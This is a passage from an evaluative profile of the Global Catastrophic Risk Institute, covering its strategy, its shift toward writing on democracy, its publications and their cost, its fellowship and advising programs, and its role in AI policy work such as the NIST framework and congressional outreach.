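Baum decided against it because he still saw a role for an independent institute that works on all the risks together. Someone has to compare how large and urgent the risks are, find the connections between them and look for solutions that take account of politics and economics. He warned that work on one risk at a time can do harm if it reduces that risk in a way that increases another. For example, nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but a program to build them could make nuclear war more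 likely.

This is a good argument that someone should do cross-risk work. It's a weaker argument for GCRI in particular, because the Cambridge center already does some of it, and Baum could presumably write many of the same papers from a university. But closing GCRI would mean losing an American institute that can take up any risk without asking a department or a government client. GCRI also has no rent or fixed fee to pay, so it can survive on very little money until its prospects improve. An organization with a lease and its own accounting staff would have had to decide much sooner whether to stay open.

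Baum spent much of 2024 trying to make GCRI more successful as an organization, including by doing many things he said he "should have done a long time ago". He expected the results to become visible during 2025 but did not guarantee that his efforts would work.

### GCRI in 2026

The most visible result so far is GCRI's new website. The team has not visibly grown. The old website's team page lists Baum as the only staff member alongside the advisors, but the page is partly out of date, since it still lists Ó hÉigeartaigh as running the Cambridge center, and he is no longer its executive director. *Bio*, a 2026 profile on Baum's personal site, mentions no GCRI colleagues. It is unclear whether GCRI has published an annual report for 2025. The series on the old website ends with 2024, and Baum's personal site doesn't mention a newer report.

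GCRI still relies on outsiders for larger projects. A report on militaries and catastrophic risk, published in August 2026, has four co-authors besides Baum, all with backgrounds in military affairs and international security. This resembles the model GCRI adopted in 2020, when it began to pay more collaborators by the project, except that GCRI now has only one person to organize the work.

The larger change is in what Baum works on. His series on democracy draws on political science and covers political corruption, declining public participation and how citizens organize. In a letter on his personal site, Baum (2026) wrote that the 2024 US election and the Trump administration had made him fearful about both American democracy and catastrophic risk. He concluded that the administration was "a major problem" but that much of the trouble went back to around the 1970s, when American political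 culture became more individualistic and less focused on civic participation.

He also concluded that experts like him had made it worse. They mostly give neutral technical advice directly to officials, which leaves out ordinary citizens and builds no political strength for when officials go wrong. His examples of a better approach include the 1980s campaigns for nuclear arms control. He also cites American climate advocates, who by his account failed with an insider strategy in the 2010s and succeeded after they involved the grassroots. He accepts that citizens can also organize for bad causes, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example.

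GCRI described itself very differently to donors in 2018. Its largest outreach effort that year was a series of discussions with senior congressional staff and other policy insiders about AI and national security. In its appeal for $1.5 million, GCRI presented this link between scholars and decision-makers as its special strength. Baum now thinks that kind of work is insufficient and, in some respects, damaging.

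The new strategy doesn't obviously make it easier for GCRI to grow. Irlam paid for policy work on AI, which is quite different from a series on American democracy. Donors who want a strictly nonpartisan think tank may dislike its criticism of a sitting president, though others who care about democracy might consider GCRI for the first time. One researcher can brief a congressional office, but organizing citizens takes many people, so GCRI would have to work through groups that already have them.

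## What has so small an institute produced, and whom has it influenced?

GCRI's annual reports for 2018 to 2024 describe 43 publications, a little over half of them research papers in academic journals. Baum lists 38 of them among his own works on *Publications*, a page on his personal site. GCRI's influence is harder to measure. Its best claim to influence concerns a US government framework for managing AI risks, though Barrett did much of the work behind that claim while at other organizations.

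### Publications by year

GCRI's yearly publication totals combine long research papers with short essays. The table lists the two separately and, for years with a known budget, shows the budget per publication.

| Year | Journal papers | Reports, chapters and conference papers | Book reviews | Articles and forum posts | Total | Budget per publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | $23,000 |
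| 2019 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | $50,000 |
| 2020 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | $43,000 |
| 2021 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | $44,000 |
| 2022 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | $39,000 |
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Not known |
| 2024 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Not known |

The 2018 figure is a count of the papers GCRI named in its report, which gave no total. For 2023, Live Forever Club, a longevity website, mentions two papers in its summary of GCRI's annual report, and GCRI announced the same two on its blog. One is a report on policies that address several catastrophic risks at once. The other is a journal article on how the public health field could prepare for nuclear winter, the severe environmental disruption that might follow a large nuclear war.

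The publications vary widely in size. One of the 2018 papers models 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start and covers 60 historical incidents, and a companion paper models the effects on people and society. GCRI believed these were the most detailed public models of nuclear war risk. For a 2024 report, GCRI and Nemesys Insights surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists on whether COVID-19 came from wild animals or from research. But the 2019 total includes a one-page book review in *Science*, which counts as one publication, just as each of these does.

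GCRI reported nine publications in each of 2021 and 2022. Six were journal papers in 2021, but only three were in 2022, when the team was spending more time on public writing about Ukraine and other events in the news.

Since 2024 Baum has mostly published short pieces through GCRI. His publication list for 2025 has five of these GCRI Commentaries and no new research papers, as the two papers dated 2025 were already in GCRI's report for 2024. In 2026 he published one journal paper, on what humanity should do with the cosmos, and 11 commentaries by early July. The series had reached number 16 by then, so other people presumably wrote the other five, probably mostly for a GCRI symposium on world peace in March. Unlike a journal paper, a commentary can respond to a war within weeks, but it doesn't go through a journal's peer review.

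### What each publication cost

GCRI's stated budgets for 2018 to 2022 total $1.44 million. It reported 36 publications in those years, an average of $40,000 each. Counting only the 18 journal papers, the average is $80,000, roughly nine months of Baum's 2019 pay.

GCRI published less in 2019 than in 2018, even though its budget rose by almost 80%. Much of this was due to timing. GCRI explained that almost everything it worked on in 2018 had come out that year, while many of its 2019 papers were still in peer review. It also said that de Neufville had needed time to get up to speed in his first full-time year, and that it had been writing more slowly to keep its standards high, which it now thought "may have been too cautious".

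Some papers are hard to assign to a year. Baum dates ten research publications to 2018, but that year's report lists six. He dates five papers to 2023, but GCRI reported three of them in 2021 or 2022, presumably because journals often post a paper online long before they assign it to an issue.

The 2018 figure was also low because Baum had often worked for well below a market salary. Part of the later increase came from GCRI paying for more of its team's time, and it would be odd to criticize the institute for that.

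GCRI's budget also covered work it never published. In 2021, GCRI interviewed a range of people about when to discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) with governments. Officials who hear about AGI might act to reduce the risks, or they might decide to build it without adequate safeguards. GCRI hadn't resolved the question by the end of the year, so it published nothing on it. It also reported eight presentations in 2021 and 13 in 2022, including one at a meeting on asteroid impacts hosted by NASA's planetary defense office.

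Some published work is missing from the totals too. In May 2018 Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers, ran a piece by Baum on preventing an AI catastrophe. Eleven outlets reprinted it, including MarketWatch, the Japan Times and the Khmer Times. The piece may well have had more readers than all six papers in that year's report.

### Co-authors and fellows

GCRI's cost per publication would have been higher if it had paid everyone who worked on its publications. The paper on the long-term future of civilization that it reported in 2018 has 14 authors. A 2021 paper on AI and sustainability, led by Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, has 15. Each counts as one GCRI publication, although the other authors' employers presumably paid for most of the work.

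GCRI quickly came to rely more on outside authors. Baum was the sole author of all four journal papers that GCRI reported in 2020. A year later, all nine of its publications had more than one author. Peter Cihon and Jonas Schuett, who were not on the core team, worked with Baum on a paper about how corporations could govern AI in the public interest. They also co-wrote a study of AI certification, in which an outside body confirms that an AI system or developer meets some standard. They and their colleagues found seven existing or proposed certification programs, and GCRI called the paper the first research study of the subject.

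GCRI paid some collaborators for temporary, part-time work. In 2021 it began naming some of them fellows through its Fellowship Program, which recognizes people who have already done good work with it. It named 12 fellows in 2021, four in 2022, and three each in 2023 and 2024. Ten of the first 12 had come through its Advising and Collaboration Program. GCRI's reports don't mention a stipend, so the fellowships probably cost it very little. They also extended its reach. Two of the 2023 fellows worked at new organizations on catastrophic risk in Africa and the Spanish-speaking world, and one 2024 fellow was working on connections with the insurance industry.

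These people helped Baum produce more but rarely published without him. Only five of the 43 publications are missing from his publication list: two essays on the pandemic in 2020, two pieces on space in 2022, and the 2023 report on policy across several risks. This helps explain how GCRI still produced five publications in 2024, when it had only two people for most of the year. Baum wrote three of that year's four journal papers alone, and the fourth with Owe, who had left two years earlier.

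### The Advising and Collaboration Program

Anyone interested in catastrophic risk can join the program by sending GCRI a short email. GCRI talks to them about their plans, introduces them to people in its network and sometimes finds them a project. In the program's first year, GCRI held 40 individual sessions, several group calls and one meeting in person.

| Year | People GCRI dealt with | Introductions made |
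|---|---|---|
| 2019 | More than 50 | 27 |
| 2020 | 50 | Not stated |
| 2021 | 81 | 44 |
| 2022 | 54 | 22 |
| 2023 | 43 | 54 |
| 2024 | 23 | 16 |

These add up to about 300 people. Baum gives a total of over 300 across seven years, so either the seventh round was small or he was rounding down. The counts are also somewhat imprecise. GCRI said in 2021 that 81 people was more than twice as many as in any earlier year, but it had reported 50 the year before.

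The program shrank along with the team, with inquiries falling from 96 in 2021 to 73 in 2022 and 50 in 2023. Staff time was probably not the only reason. The two people left at GCRI in 2023 still held 44 individual calls and made more introductions than in any other year with a known figure. At an hour each, the calls would have taken one person little more than a week, plus preparation and follow-up. GCRI reported that about half of that year's participants wanted to work on AI governance. The respondents came from 15 countries, including Kenya, Vietnam and the Philippines.

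This is very cheap support for people starting out, especially those with no other contacts in the field. It's much less clear how many of them did useful work because of it. Four of the 2021 participants were due to present research at that year's Society for Risk Analysis meeting, and GCRI expected its work with participants to lead to several co-authored papers. But its annual reports don't cover what earlier participants did later, and someone motivated enough to write to a think tank might have found a way into the field anyway.

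### What outsiders thought of the work

In its 2018 appeal, GCRI quoted an outside analyst, a donor who had compared organizations working on AI risk in December 2017. The analyst put GCRI's spending that year at about $117,000 and said the figure seemed "shockingly low". Baum's list has eight research publications dated 2017, or about $15,000 of spending per publication.

The analyst had friends at several of the other organizations but none at GCRI, and chose to make significant donations to only two groups, GCRI and the much larger Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These facts make the praise more convincing than most praise in fundraising appeals.

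The analyst had reservations about individual papers, though. Baum had proposed that people worried about present-day AI and people worried about future AI should stop arguing and work together, and the analyst didn't see why either side would agree. Barrett had built a method for deciding which research on catastrophic risks is worth paying for, but applied it to only a few measures against nuclear war and comets. The analyst was also not fully convinced by a paper on whose values an AI system should follow, and thought Baum's left-wing views came through too strongly in it.

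The comparison also covered only work on AI and relied mainly on published papers, because outsiders can't easily judge a workshop or a private meeting. This favored GCRI, which published a lot. The verdict is now nine years old, and GCRI's budget had more than tripled by 2021, so the quote is weak evidence about whether the larger institute was good value.

The analyst particularly admired Baum's 2017 survey of projects trying to build AGI, which found 45 of them in 30 countries. The main criticism was that the survey should have done more to distinguish serious contenders from the rest, since DeepMind seemed far more capable than many of the small groups listed beside it. Fitzgerald led a 2020 update that found 72 projects in 37 countries. The projects had become smaller on average and more concentrated in private companies. A count like this helps identify who would need to follow a new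 rule on AGI, but it can't show who is likely to build AGI first.

According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, by the small research group AI Impacts, GCRI was at the end of 2016 the main long-standing center for AI strategy apart from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a related center, though it was much smaller than either. GCRI had started early on a subject that few others were studying, so its papers were more likely to be noticed than they would be today.

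Other scholars have sometimes engaged with GCRI's work at length. In 2015 Baum argued that countries should change the weapons they use for deterrence so that a war could not cause nuclear winter. The journal *Contemporary Security Policy* held a symposium on the idea, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran a debate about it. Most think-tank papers get far less attention, but Baum's list includes no example of a government adopting the proposal.

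### The NIST framework

Barrett started his work on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in early 2021 with Irlam's money and soon continued it from Berkeley. NIST published the framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. Under the framework, organizations should safely stop developing and deploying any AI system that presents a catastrophic risk until they can sufficiently manage that risk.

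This is the kind of result Barrett wanted, but it's hard to say how much he contributed to it. NIST consulted many organizations and might have included something about catastrophic risk without him. In 2021 and 2022, GCRI described the aim of his work but didn't claim responsibility for any particular wording.

Several others could also claim a share of any credit. GCRI thanked Jared Brown of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, for his "instrumental role" in making the work possible. By 2022 GCRI was describing the work as an outreach effort by several organizations. Barrett led the effort from his posts at the two Berkeley organizations, with GCRI in a supporting role.

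GCRI probably deserves most credit for the beginning, when Barrett had no other funding for the work. A few months of his time can't have cost much, so if his advice did affect the text, that was an excellent use of Irlam's money. But GCRI and both Berkeley groups could all reasonably list this success, so a donor adding up such successes across organizations should be careful not to count it more than once.

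### Congress and other policy work

GCRI made a bolder claim about its 2018 discussions with congressional staff, reporting that they had "a tangible impact" on the policy conversation, mainly by raising concern about AI's harmful unintended consequences. It had seen a chance to "get in on the ground floor" while AI was just becoming a national security issue, and it also helped other experts on AI and catastrophic risk take part.

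The evidence for this comes mainly from GCRI itself. Its report doesn't name a congressional office, a bill or a hearing that changed as a result. There may be good reasons for the omission, since congressional staff speak more freely if they don't expect to appear in an annual report, and GCRI said a year later that it could not fully report its private conversations. Still, "policy conversation" is so vague a term that almost any later interest in AI safety could seem to confirm the claim. The best support is that GCRI kept finding people to talk to. In 2020 it also reported outreach to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. This makes it believable that GCRI took part in such conversations, but it doesn't show that Congress did anything differently.

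GCRI likewise reported taking part in other policy work, but not what changed as a result. In 2019 it joined discussions about the design of an international AI panel that France and Canada had proposed, where it could draw on its knowledge of the United Nations climate panel. In 2022 it responded to a White House request for comments on the national plan for AI research.

GCRI had a more direct role in P2863, a standard on how organizations should govern their use of AI. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, was developing it. Baum and Owe, who made up half of GCRI's core team in 2022, both joined the expert group drafting it and pressed for attention to catastrophic risks, the environment and nonhumans. The draft was still in progress when Owe left at the end of 2022, and GCRI's report for 2024 doesn't mention it.
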